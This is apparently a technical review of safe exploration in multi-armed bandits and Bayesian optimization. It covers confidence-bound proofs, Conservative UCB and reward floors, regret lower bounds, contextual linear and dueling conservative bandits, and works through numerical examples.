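# Safe Exploration in Bandits and Bayesian Optimization

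## Why study safe exploration with bandits?

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while limiting the harm the trials do. It comes up wherever someone must choose repeatedly among options whose effects nobody fully knows, such as doses of a new drug, settings of a robot's controller, or versions of a web page that earns a company its revenue. To find out whether an unfamiliar option is harmful, the learner has to try it, or something like it, and the trial may do the harm. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes an invented company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, but has to experiment on its customers to find a better website.

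In AI safety, the usual historical reference for safe exploration is a section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). It points out that common exploration rules either pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, without trying to avoid danger. An agent exploring this way may lose a few points in an Atari game, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Designers can hard-code protection against a few failures they foresee, but this gets harder as the number of possible failures grows, as in the paper's example of an agent running a power grid. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) still calls safe exploration a fundamental challenge.

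A bandit is about the simplest model that contains the dilemma of safe exploration, and it is simple enough for exact proofs. Bandits are also related to Bayesian optimization, a practical method for tuning a system with a small number of costly experiments. There, one "action" can be a complete set of controller parameters, tested over a whole run of the machine. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies of such tuning on physical hardware, where a bad choice of parameters can break the equipment.

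### The bandit model

A stochastic multi-armed bandit has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round t, the learner picks one arm aₜ and receives a random reward whose distribution depends only on that arm. The learner does not know the distributions and never sees the rewards the other arms would have given. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, but the problem was first motivated by medicine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) recounts that Thompson took it up in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must decide which treatment the next patient gets.

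Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ⋆ for the highest mean. The learner's regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ⋆ − Σₜ μ(aₜ),

the expected reward it lost by not playing the best arm from the start. (Many papers call this pseudo-regret, because it compares means and ignores the luck of individual draws.) A learner that settles on the wrong arm has regret proportional to T. Good learners achieve √T or even log T. Where a safety limit rules out some arms, μ⋆ refers to the best permitted arm, so the learner loses nothing by declining an unsafe one.

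Proofs also need an assumption about the noise in the rewards. The standard one is that the noise ξ is sub-Gaussian, meaning that it has mean zero and, for some constant κ and every λ, E[exp(λξ)] ≤ exp(λ²κ²/2). Then ξ exceeds a value x > 0 with probability at most exp(−x²/2κ²), which is the usual tail bound for a normal distribution with standard deviation κ. Bounded zero-mean noise is always sub-Gaussian, but the noise in a cost that is usually small and very occasionally enormous may not be.

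With that assumption, we can put a confidence interval around an arm's average reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses the radius r = √(2 log T / n) after n plays of an arm. For a fixed n, the average lies within r of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. If T is 10,000, the radius is about 0.43 after 100 plays and 0.14 after 1,000. The ends of the interval are the arm's lower and upper confidence bounds.

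The upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB, plays the arm with the highest upper bound in each round. An arm can have a high upper bound because its average is high or because the learner has barely tried it, and either is a reason to play it. The analysis is short. Suppose that all the intervals contain the true means and that UCB picks arm a. Then

μ(a) + 2r(a) ≥ UCB(a) ≥ UCB(best arm) ≥ μ⋆,

so the arm falls short of the best by at most 2r(a). Since r(a) shrinks with every play, an arm that is worse by Δ gets at most about 8 log T / Δ² plays, and it contributes regret of order log T / Δ.

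UCB is a poor safety rule because it starts by playing every arm once, including lethal doses. After that, it gives a larger bonus to arms it has played less. With T = 10,000 and an arm that is worse than the best by 0.5, the bound on the number of times UCB plays that arm is still almost 300. Methods for safe bandits therefore usually combine optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of safety, judging each action's safety by its worst plausible value.

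### The proof pattern

The argument for UCB used probability only once, in assuming that all the intervals hold. Proofs of most guarantees for safe bandits follow the same pattern. They first show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds for every arm are correct in every round. The rest is ordinary algebra that assumes the bounds are correct. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, uses one such condition and two short deterministic lemmas to prove logarithmic regret for UCB, a linear variant, and a finite-arm variant based on Gaussian processes (models that give a mean and an uncertainty at every input).

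The number of times the learner plays an arm depends on the arm's earlier rewards, so the proof that the event is likely cannot treat the number of samples as fixed in advance. The textbook instead models each arm as a tape that already holds T rewards, where the j-th play reads the j-th cell. It then bounds the average of the first j cells for every j and every arm, and adds up the failure probabilities. The total is at most K·T·2/T⁴, which is below 2/T² when there are fewer arms than rounds.

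Wu and colleagues want a bound that holds however long the run lasts, with a δ chosen by the user. After s plays of an arm, they use the radius √(2 log(Ks³/δ)/s). The error probability allowed at the s-th sample then shrinks like δ/(Ks³), and these probabilities have a finite sum of order δ. Because δ is inside a logarithm, making it much smaller widens the interval only slightly. With ten arms and 100 plays, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens the interval by about 11%.

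The proof of safety can be a single line of algebra. Let τ be the limit on expected cost, and let the learner play an action only if the upper confidence bound on its cost is at most τ. If the confidence bounds hold in every round, which has probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected cost never exceeds τ. The chance that the learner ever breaks the limit is therefore at most δ. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to reward. Before their algorithm tries an arm, it computes the worst plausible total reward that would result, and if that is too low, it plays a familiar default instead.

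### What δ covers

The failure probability δ is the chance that the certificate is wrong somewhere in the run. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs contain no violation. The theorem does not bound the violations in the other runs, so the learner might exceed the limit once by a little or in every round by a lot. δ also does not include the chance that the assumptions are false. If the noise has heavier tails than the analyst assumed, the theorem no longer bounds the real failure rate.

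In a regret analysis, the event that a confidence bound fails can be absorbed into the expected regret. Krishnamurthy sets δ = 1/(KT), so that some bound fails with probability at most 1/T, which adds at most one expected play of each inferior arm over T rounds. This is negligible as long as no single round can do much harm. If one violation can kill a patient, averaging over failures is not adequate, and the guarantee has to state δ explicitly.

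Harm can also occur when the certificate is right, because the constraint itself may permit it. Most safe-bandit papers limit the expected cost of an action. Suppose that a dose has an expected toxicity exactly at the limit and that patients vary symmetrically around it. Half of them exceed the limit, and the learner has obeyed its constraint perfectly. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, press this objection for cases where a stronger action also makes the outcome more variable. In their model the action a is like a dose between 0 and 1, and a known increasing function g(a) scales both the mean cost and the noise. They want the cost that actually occurs to stay within τ with probability at least 1 − ε, and it is enough that

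g(a)·(c + κ√(2 log(1/ε))) ≤ τ,

where c is the patient's mean cost at full dose. For ε = 0.05 the margin inside the bracket is about 2.45κ. The tolerance ε is a different quantity from the chance of misestimating c, and the paper keeps the two apart (under the letters δ and δ′ respectively, which invites confusion with the δ of other papers). More data shrinks the uncertainty about c and does nothing to ε. Even a learner that knew c exactly could, at ε = 0.01, exceed the limit about ten times in 1,000 rounds and still satisfy the constraint.

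### Three kinds of limit

Papers on safe bandits impose three different kinds of limit:

- A floor on cumulative reward: at every round t, the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α) times what a default action would have earned.
- A per-round constraint: the action chosen in each round must have an expected cost of at most τ.
- A total resource budget, as in *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013): the costs of the whole run must not add up to more than a given amount, in whatever order the learner spends it.

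The terminology is confusing. *Near-Linear MIR Algorithms for Stochastically-Ordered Priors* (2025), for instance, calls both the reward floor and per-round limits "stage-wise" because the learner has to meet the floor in each round, though it notes that the floor applies to a running total. That difference matters in practice. If each round is a new patient, a reward floor or a total budget lets the learner use slack from the first forty-nine patients to take more risk with the fiftieth, which a per-round constraint does not allow.

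### Why the learner must know something in advance

Suppose a safety constraint applies in every round, the arms are unrelated, and two possible worlds differ only in arm k, which the learner has never tried. Arm k is safe in world A and unsafe in world B. Until the learner first plays k, its observations have the same distribution in both worlds, so the probability that it ever plays k is also the same. If the learner must avoid unsafe arms with probability at least 1 − δ in world B, it can play k with probability at most δ. The same limit then applies in world A, where k might be the best arm. To try k with higher probability, the learner must either give up the guarantee or have prior knowledge that rules out world B.

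It normally has two parts. One is a known safe action. Without one, the argument already applies in round one. The same point applies in richer settings than bandits. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that with no information about a system's dynamics, no first action is safe under all possible dynamics, and *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) gives its learner an initial safe set for this reason.

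The other part is a link between actions, so that trying a safe one reveals something about untried ones nearby. Without this link, a learner that starts with one safe action can only repeat it. If cost is a linear function of an action's features, observations can be informative about distant actions, but a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function can change between two inputs, supports inferences only over short distances. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the original form of SafeOpt, a Gaussian-process method, assumes both a set of known safe inputs and a known Lipschitz constant. Suppose a machine setting's true performance is 5 units above the safety threshold, and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every setting within 2.5 units is then safe, even if untested. If the real rate of change is 4, the same calculation will include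 settings that may be unsafe.

Dragazis and Pacchiano's method still relies on prior knowledge, although they advertise that it needs no initial safe action. Nobody has to supply one because it follows from the modelling assumptions. They assume that a dose of zero has no cost, and known bounds on the patient's features and on the cost parameters certify that a small interval of doses above zero is also safe.

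Researchers who do without it have to accept some unsafe trials and count them. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) uses a sequential statistical test that discards every unsafe arm with probability one in a finite expected number of rounds, but may also discard some safe arms. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) uses optimistic estimates of both reward and safety, and proves that the number of unsafe plays grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. It mentions clinical trials as an application, but they seem a poor fit, since each unsafe play would mean giving a patient an unsafe treatment.

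A floor on cumulative reward requires fewer assumptions. Wu and colleagues need a default action but no link between arms, because they assume that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Trying an unknown arm once can then lose only a limited amount of reward, and the learner can first build up enough reward above the floor to cover that loss.

### What a bandit leaves out

In a basic stochastic bandit, playing an arm changes what the learner knows but not the environment, so any harm from an action appears in that round's cost and does not carry over to later rounds. In many of the cases that worried Amodei and colleagues, actions have lasting effects. A helicopter's dive is harmless for a few seconds and fatal later, and a badly chosen action may trap an agent in a situation it cannot leave. Modeling these cases requires a state that actions can change, as in a Markov decision process. Bubeck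 and Cesa-Bianchi describe an intermediate model, the Markovian bandit, in which each arm has a state that changes when the learner plays it, but the transition probabilities are typically known and the difficulty is mostly computational.

In problems with states, safety depends on the whole policy rather than on single actions. Vignola and colleagues require the expected cost summed over an episode to stay below a limit in every episode of learning. In place of a known safe action, they use a policy that is safe under every dynamics model consistent with their prior knowledge.

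The bandit model also omits the people around the learner. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses a self-driving-car accident that the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed on the company's "inadequate safety culture". No confidence bound on an action's cost would have detected that problem.

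## How can a learner avoid earning less than a default action?

A floor on cumulative reward lets a learner look for something better than its default action, at a price that Wu and colleagues work out. In their model, the default is arm 0 and has mean reward μ0, and there are K alternatives. With a conservative fraction α chosen by the user, the learner must satisfy at every round t

μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ0·t.

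The conservative budget is the left side minus the right side. Each play of the default adds αμ0 to it. Each play of an alternative with mean μᵢ changes it by μᵢ − (1 − α)μ0, so an arm slightly worse than the default can still add to the budget, and only arms with means below (1 − α)μ0 reduce it.

If μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the default earns 0.5 a round while the floor rises by 0.45, so each default play adds 0.05 to the learner's surplus above the floor. An untried arm's mean is only guaranteed to be at least 0, so the learner needs a surplus of 0.45 to try one safely, which takes nine default plays to build.

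The floor, like most limits on cost, applies to expected values, but a company pays its bills out of actual revenue. If a single reward has a standard deviation of 1, the total over t rounds typically differs from its expectation by about √t, while the default's expected total is only 0.05t above the floor. The noise exceeds this margin until about round 400, so even a learner that always chooses the default can easily have its actual total fall below the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives, and assumes that the default's reward is a known constant.

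### Saving before exploring

The obvious method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the default until the budget covers the largest loss that exploration could plausibly cause in the whole run, and then run UCB without further checks. Let R be a high-probability bound on UCB's regret over T rounds, which is of order √(KT·log(log T/δ)). Building this budget takes about R/(αμ0) rounds. If the default is worse than the best arm by a fixed amount, each of those rounds adds regret, so the total regret is also of order R/(αμ0). The constraint therefore multiplies the regret by 1/(αμ0), which is 20 in the example. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.0001 and a leading constant of 1, R is about 676, so building the budget would take about 13,500 rounds, longer than the run itself.

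Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (a different Wu), trace this to the amount saved. BudgetFirst saves for T rounds of exploration, but the budget it needs does not depend on T. Write Δ0 for the gap between the best arm and the default. After m rounds of exploration, UCB's regret is at most about c√(Km) for some constant c, ignoring logarithms. The floor is Δ0 + αμ0 below the best arm in each of those rounds, so the shortfall against the floor is at most

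c√(Km) − (Δ0 + αμ0)·m.

The shortfall peaks at c²K / 4(Δ0 + αμ0) and then falls. Dividing the peak by αμ0 gives the number of default plays needed to cover it, and each of them adds Δ0 to the regret. The constraint therefore adds a term of order KΔ0 / (αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) to the usual √(KT) regret instead of multiplying it. Playing the default exactly this many times in advance requires knowing Δ0, which a learner usually doesn't know.

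### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between saving and exploring as the data allow. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for every alternative, with the lower end never below 0.
2. It picks the arm with the highest upper bound as its candidate, as UCB would.
3. It computes the worst plausible budget if it played the candidate. Past default plays count at μ0, while past plays of alternatives and the candidate itself count at their current lower bounds. From this total it subtracts (1 − α)μ0t.
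4. If the result is at least zero, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default.

Step 3 values past plays using the current confidence bounds. The learner may have valued an arm's first plays at zero when it made them, but it values them more highly as the arm's confidence interval narrows, which frees budget.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stays above the floor in every round and has regret

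O(√(TKL) + KL/(αμ0)).

Here T is the number of rounds, K the number of alternatives, and L = 2 log(KT³/δ) the logarithmic factor from the confidence radius √(L/s) after s plays. The first term is the regret of unconstrained UCB, and the second is the regret added by the constraint, which grows with T only through L. But L is not small. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.0001, it is about 76, or about 18 with a more carefully derived radius that Wu and colleagues recommend in practice. A user who only needs the floor to hold in expectation can run the same algorithm with δ = 1/T and a slightly smaller α.

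Safety follows from step 4 whenever the intervals hold, so the work in the proof is to bound how often the learner plays the default. Consider the last round in which it did so, and suppose the default is not the best arm. The candidate must have failed the budget test. Let N0 and Nᵢ be the earlier plays of the default and of arm i, and λᵢ the arm's lower bound. Rearranging the failed test gives

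αμ0·N0 < (1 − α)μ0 + Σᵢ Nᵢ·((1 − α)μ0 − λᵢ).

The left side is what the default plays have earned for the budget, and each term of the sum is the debt the learner has to assume for one alternative. When the intervals hold, λᵢ is at most two radii below the true mean, so arm i's debt is at most

Nᵢ·((1 − α)μ0 − μᵢ) + 2√(L·Nᵢ).

(The printed proof allows one radius here where the definitions give two, but this affects only the constants.)

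If the arm is above the floor, the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the square root, so the debt peaks and then shrinks. If the arm is below the floor, the debt would keep growing, but UCB stops choosing an arm that is worse than the best by Δᵢ after about 4L/Δᵢ² plays. Together, the two cases give a debt of order L/max{Δᵢ, Δ0 − Δᵢ}. That maximum is at least Δ0/2, so the total debt from K arms is at most of order KL/Δ0. The learner needs about KL/(αμ0Δ0) default plays to cover this debt. Each adds Δ0 to the regret, so Δ0 cancels and the total added regret is about KL/(αμ0).

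The bound is pessimistic when the default is nearly the best arm and the others are clearly bad. UCB then discards the bad arms quickly, and playing the default to offset the losses from trying them adds little regret.

The debt rises and then falls in an example with μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, as before, and a single alternative whose mean is 0.6. For simplicity, the example assumes that the alternative's sample mean is exact and that L is fixed at 10. The lower bound after s trials is 0.6 − √(10/s), or zero if that is negative. It is zero for the first 27 trials, so each of them needs nine default plays, or 243 altogether. After that, the debt is √(10s) − 0.15s. It peaks near 16.7 after about 111 trials, when the learner has needed about 333 default plays in total. The debt reaches zero after about 444 trials, when the lower bound reaches 0.45.

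At the peak, the arm has actually added 0.15 × 111, or about 16.7, to the budget. The learner has played the default 333 times, with a regret of 0.1 each time, to guard against a loss that did not occur.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect in a simulation in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*. When they gave Conservative UCB the exact budget, its regret was almost the same as plain UCB's. With the usual estimated budget, its regret was much higher. Nearly all the extra regret in that problem therefore came from loose lower bounds rather than from the floor itself.

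Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, which also handles changing contexts, makes two changes. For past exploratory plays, it adds up the rewards the learner received and subtracts one allowance for noise, instead of using a separate lower bound for each arm. If the arm UCB picks fails the budget test, it looks for the most promising arm that passes before falling back on the default. They could not prove a better order of regret, since the old algorithm's is already optimal in the worst case, but theirs did better in experiments on synthetic and real data. They also show that when a manager checks the floor only periodically, regret gets closer to that of an unconstrained learner as the checks become rarer.

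### What any learner must pay

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, had already shown that favouring one arm increases worst-case regret relative to others. If a learner's worst-case regret relative to one arm is at most B, then relative to some other arm it is at least of order TK/B. Setting B to αμ0T, the shortfall from the default that a floor at the end of the run allows, gives K/(αμ0). Up to a logarithmic factor, this is the regret that the constraint adds to Conservative UCB's bound. A learner that sees the rewards of all the arms in each round can protect a default with almost no extra regret, whereas a bandit learner has to give up a round to observe another arm.

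Lattimore's lower bound is for learners who do not know the default's mean. Wu and colleagues prove one that holds even for learners who do, as long as μ0 is not too close to 0 or 1. Suppose that in every environment the learner's expected total at the end of the run is at least (1 − α)μ0T. Then in some environment its expected regret is at least

max{ K/(51.5·αμ0), √(KT)/7.2 }.

To see where the first term comes from, suppose all the alternatives are worse than the default by Δ. The learner needs about 1/(4Δ²) plays of an alternative to rule out that it is better by Δ, so checking all K loses about K/(4Δ) in reward. At Δ = K/(4αμ0T), this loss equals αμ0T, the most the learner may lose over the whole run. A learner that respects the floor therefore cannot reliably detect an improvement of this size, and missing it forgoes ΔT = K/(4αμ0) in reward.

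The theorem requires the floor to hold only in the final round. Conservative UCB stays above the floor in every round and still matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so the worst-case regret is about the same under either requirement. On a particular problem the difference can be large, because a learner that must stay above the floor from the start cannot explore much early on.

The lower bound is also uninformative for moderate values of α. With μ0 = 0.5, four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the first term exceeds the second only when α is below about 0.006. For a company that can lose 10%, the theorem does not establish any regret beyond that of ordinary learning. Yang and colleagues note that the K/(αμ0) bound requires Δ0 to be at least nine times αμ0. Their lower bound also covers smaller values of Δ0, and has the same form as the penalty derived above, KΔ0 / (αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)).

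### The simulation

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a problem with a default mean of 0.5 and alternatives with means 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging the results over about 4,000 repetitions. In runs of 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached zero. With α fixed at 0.1, it did nearly as well as UCB once the runs were long enough. BudgetFirst was much too cautious.

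With these means, L = 18 and α = 0.1, the theorem's explicit bound on regret over 10,000 rounds is about 6,500. Playing the default in every round would give a regret of only 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the algorithm is useful for runs of this length, and only the simulation supports using it.

The simulation is a mild test of exploration under a floor. At α = 0.1 the worst arms are only 0.05 below the floor, so one default play makes up for one bad trial. Even a learner that played all five arms equally often would earn 0.46 a round on average, which is above the floor. We can't infer from these results how much regret the algorithm would have if some alternatives were far worse.

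Unbalanced MOSS, Lattimore's algorithm, had very low regret in the same simulation. It scores arms much as UCB does, but subtracts a fixed penalty from each score, with a larger penalty for the alternatives than for the default. Wu and colleagues tuned the penalties to meet the constraint on total reward only in the last round. For 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the penalties are about 0.028 for an alternative and 0.014 for the default, which is tiny compared with the bonus for an arm the learner has barely tried. Unbalanced MOSS therefore explores immediately, without checking a running total, and can use what it learns for the rest of the run. However, it broke the constraint in early rounds, so a company that needs cash every month could not use it.

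### When the default's mean is unknown

So far the learner has known μ0, which is reasonable for a web page that has been running for years. If the learner doesn't know μ0, it can estimate it from its own default plays. Because μ0 appears on both sides of the constraint, in the rewards collected and in the floor, Wu and colleagues combine the two into the single term (N0 − (1 − α)t)·μ0 and use the upper confidence bound on μ0. A high μ0 is the worst case when its coefficient is negative, and otherwise the default plays alone have already met the floor. The regret bound keeps the same order, with one constant rising from 6 to 7, and in the simulation the loss from not knowing μ0 was small.

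Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the learner has played the default 700 times and knows μ0 to within 0.1. The bracket is 700 − 900 = −200, so the uncertainty about μ0 takes 20 off the worst-case budget. If the learner had used the lower bound for the 700 plays and the upper bound for the floor, the uncertainty would have taken off 160, although μ0 cannot be both low and high. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) generalises this approach by bounding the difference between a candidate and the default directly. In Cheng's experiments with linear rewards, the learner played the default much less often.

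### Adversarial rewards

Wu and colleagues also drop the assumption that each alternative has a fixed mean. In their adversarial version, the alternatives' rewards can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and only the default's reward stays fixed at μ0. Keeping the floor is easier here because the constraint now applies to the rewards received, which the learner can add up. Before each round, the learner checks whether its total would still meet the floor if the next reward were zero. If so, it lets a standard adversarial bandit algorithm choose, and otherwise it plays the default, so the floor holds with certainty.

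The regret bound, however, is worse. If the learner must play the default at round t, it must have earned about αμ0t less than the default alone would have. The adversarial algorithm's regret bound limits this shortfall to about L√(Kt), where L is again a logarithmic factor, so the last forced default play comes no later than about t = KL²/(αμ0)². The proof counts every round up to then as a complete loss, which gives a penalty of order KL²/(αμ0)², compared with KL/(αμ0) in the stochastic case. With αμ0 = 0.05, K = 4, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.0001, the explicit penalty is about 90 million, so the bound is uninformative because the learner cannot lose more than 10,000 in that many rounds.

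Wu and colleagues left open whether the gap came from the algorithm, the analysis or the problem itself, and the question still appears to be open. Lattimore's adversarial algorithm has regret of order TK/B up to a logarithmic factor, which would give the smaller penalty. However, it limits the learner's loss relative to the default only in expectation and only at the end of the run. Any extra difficulty must therefore come from requiring the learner to stay above the floor in every round or with high probability.

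Stronger protection is possible when the default is instead a random mixture that plays every action with at least some fixed probability. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) keeps expected regret relative to such a default to at most 1, whatever the adversary does. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this approach to learners that choose a set of arms in each round and see the loss of each. Its algorithm mixes the default with a learning algorithm, and doubles the weight on the learning algorithm when estimated losses show that the default is doing clearly worse. Expected regret relative to the default grows only logarithmically, and relative to the best fixed action it is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

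The baseline must play every arm some of the time, so that following it also provides information about the alternatives. A company that already shows each version of its page to a few customers has such a baseline, but one with a single default page does not. Hu and colleagues prove that without this coverage, a learner that keeps its regret relative to the baseline logarithmic can be forced to incur regret of order T/log T relative to the best action. Their guarantee also holds only in expectation, and logarithmic regret can still let the learner earn less than the required percentage of the baseline's reward in early rounds. So these results do not close the gap that Wu and colleagues left.

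### What a protected total permits

Under a reward floor, a learner can carry forward a large budget of slack. In the running example, 900 default plays build a budget of 45, enough to play a zero-reward arm 100 times in a row. If the learner finds the arm with mean 0.6, each play of that arm adds 0.15 to the budget, three times as much as a default play. The constraint does not require the learner to abandon a worthless arm, though Conservative UCB would normally do so once the arm's upper bound had fallen far enough.

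This matters more than it appears to when mean rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one action could lose 100 units, two hundred times what the default earns in a round. To try it blind, the learner would need a budget of 100.45, which it could build by playing the default for 2,009 rounds. It could then try the action without ever violating the constraint. This is reasonable if the units are dollars and the company can afford the loss, but not if the loss is a patient's death.

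*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) instead requires several cooperating learners to keep up with the default in every round, and notes that this leaves no free exploration. Surplus reward from earlier rounds no longer counts, so however often the learners play the default, they still can't try an action they know nothing about.

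## Does that guarantee survive changing contexts and preference feedback?

Wu and colleagues' default earns the same expected reward in every round, and the learner has to try each alternative separately. A company that personalises advertisements instead has a default policy that picks an advertisement for each visitor, so the default's expected reward changes with the visitor, and there are too many combinations of visitor and advertisement to try one by one. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the reward floor to this setting by assuming that expected reward is linear in known features.

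### A default that depends on the context

In each round the learner sees a set of actions, each with a vector φ of d features describing both the action and the visitor. These features may change from round to round. An action's expected reward is ⟨θ⋆, φ⟩, the inner product of φ with a fixed, unknown vector θ⋆. The default policy picks one of the available actions, and its expected reward rₜ is known. At every round t, the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α)(r₁ + … + rₜ).

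The algorithm is called CLUCB, for conservative linear UCB. It fits an estimate θ̂ to the rewards of its exploratory plays by regularised least squares, and keeps a confidence set C of all θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where V = λI + Σ φφᵀ.

The sum runs over past exploratory plays, and λ is the regularisation constant. C is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions the learner has explored often. Its radius β is of order √(d log(t/δ)), which is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, C contains θ⋆ in every round.

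CLUCB's candidate is the action with the highest reward under the most favourable θ in C. Let z be the sum of the feature vectors from all past exploratory plays. CLUCB plays the candidate only if

min over θ in C of ⟨θ, z + φ⟩ + (rewards rᵢ from past default plays) ≥ (1 − α)(r₁ + … + rₜ),

and otherwise plays the default.

Conservative UCB gives each arm its own lower bound, whereas CLUCB uses one worst-case θ for the whole history, so errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has played two actions 50 times each, and their feature vectors are orthogonal unit vectors. Separate lower bounds would subtract 14.0β from the estimated total, and the joint bound would subtract 9.9β.

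The regret analysis follows the rise and fall of debt from the previous section. Let r be the least the default ever earns in a round and Δ its smallest gap to the best action. If the learner has played the default n times and explored m times when it last falls back, then, ignoring logarithms,

αr·n ≤ c·d√m − (Δ + αr)·m

for some constant c. The right side peaks at a value of order d²/(Δ + αr), so the number of default plays is of order d²/(αr(αr + Δ)). (Two theorems in the paper print this factor inconsistently, and this is the version that follows from the proof.) Each default play costs at most the default's largest gap, so the constraint adds a fixed amount to linear UCB's regret of order d√T. The number of actions does not appear, and there may be infinitely many. But the added amount is fixed only if δ is. If the user sets δ = 1/T, T comes back through the logarithms.

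The constants are again very large. The explicit bound allows about 130 million default plays when d = 4, r = 0.5, α = 0.1, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, and the noise level, λ and the bounds on vector lengths all equal 1. In Kazerouni and colleagues' simulation, CLUCB's regret per round was converging to that of linear UCB within 40,000 rounds. CLUCB never broke the floor in the first 1,000 rounds, whereas linear UCB often did, especially for small α. However, the simulation used 100 actions with fixed features, so it did not test changing contexts.

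If the default's rewards are unknown, the learner must estimate them from the same θ. In rounds where it played the default, the same reward appears on both sides of the constraint, which leaves α times that reward as surplus. A second algorithm, CLUCB2, adds a lower bound on this surplus to a lower bound on the exploratory rewards, then compares the sum with an upper bound on (1 − α) times what the default would have earned in the other rounds. It also learns from default plays, which CLUCB ignores. The bound on default plays becomes d²/(αr)², up to logarithms and constants, so it no longer shrinks when the default is clearly inferior. With the numbers above, this factor is three times larger. CLUCB2 still needs to know a positive lower bound on the default's reward. Its test also uses a different worst-case θ for each part, a kind of double counting that Cheng's method avoids.

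The floor still applies to a running total, so the learner can fall below it for some visitors if surplus from others makes up the difference. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) compares each decision with the baseline separately, but it bounds the expected number of violations instead of ruling them out.

### Protecting the reward actually received

CLUCB protects expected reward, while *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* presents GenCB, which protects the reward actually received on every sample path. GenCB can wrap any standard bandit algorithm, and it lets that algorithm choose an arm only if the learner's total would still meet the floor after a reward of zero. Otherwise it plays the default. Wu and colleagues use the same check against adversarial rewards, but it adds much less regret when rewards are stochastic. GenCB's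 expected regret is at most that of the wrapped algorithm plus a constant. This constant does not depend on T because random variation in m exploratory rewards changes their total by only about √m, while the margin above the floor grows in proportion to m once the learner has found good arms.

The guarantee has no failure probability, but it needs stronger assumptions. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the default must give a known, constant reward. According to a footnote in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution*, a default whose reward varies within a known positive interval would also work after a small change to the test. This is plausible only if the floor is a fraction of the reward the default would actually have given in each round. It can't be true in general if the floor is a fraction of the default's mean. Suppose the default gives 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability and α = 0.1. The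 floor after one round is 0.45, so playing the default falls below it half the time, and an untried arm may give no reward. The constant-reward assumption fits a bank deposit well, which is one of the paper's examples, but not a web page whose revenue varies from visitor to visitor.

Where the assumptions hold, the stronger constraint doesn't necessarily make a learner more cautious. GenCB counts the rewards it observed instead of their lower confidence bounds, and in the paper's experiments it played the default less often than CLUCB and had lower regret. Observed rewards also include luck, so after a run of good draws a learner may use the surplus to play poor arms.

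### When the learner sees only comparisons

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) removes numerical rewards. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a user two items and observes only which one the user prefers. The usual model, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, gives each item x a utility f(x). The user prefers x to y with probability σ(f(x) − f(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

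Adding 10 to every utility leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether the learner has earned 90% of the default's utility. Deb and colleagues therefore measure an item by its score s(x), the probability that it would beat the best item available in that round. The best item scores exactly 1/2, and the others score less. For displayed pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and default items bᵢ, the constraint at every round t is

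Σ max{s(xᵢ), s(yᵢ)} ≥ (1 − α) Σ s(bᵢ).

Because the constraint uses the maximum, it applies only to the better of the two items. Showing the default next to the worst available item satisfies it just as well as showing the default twice.

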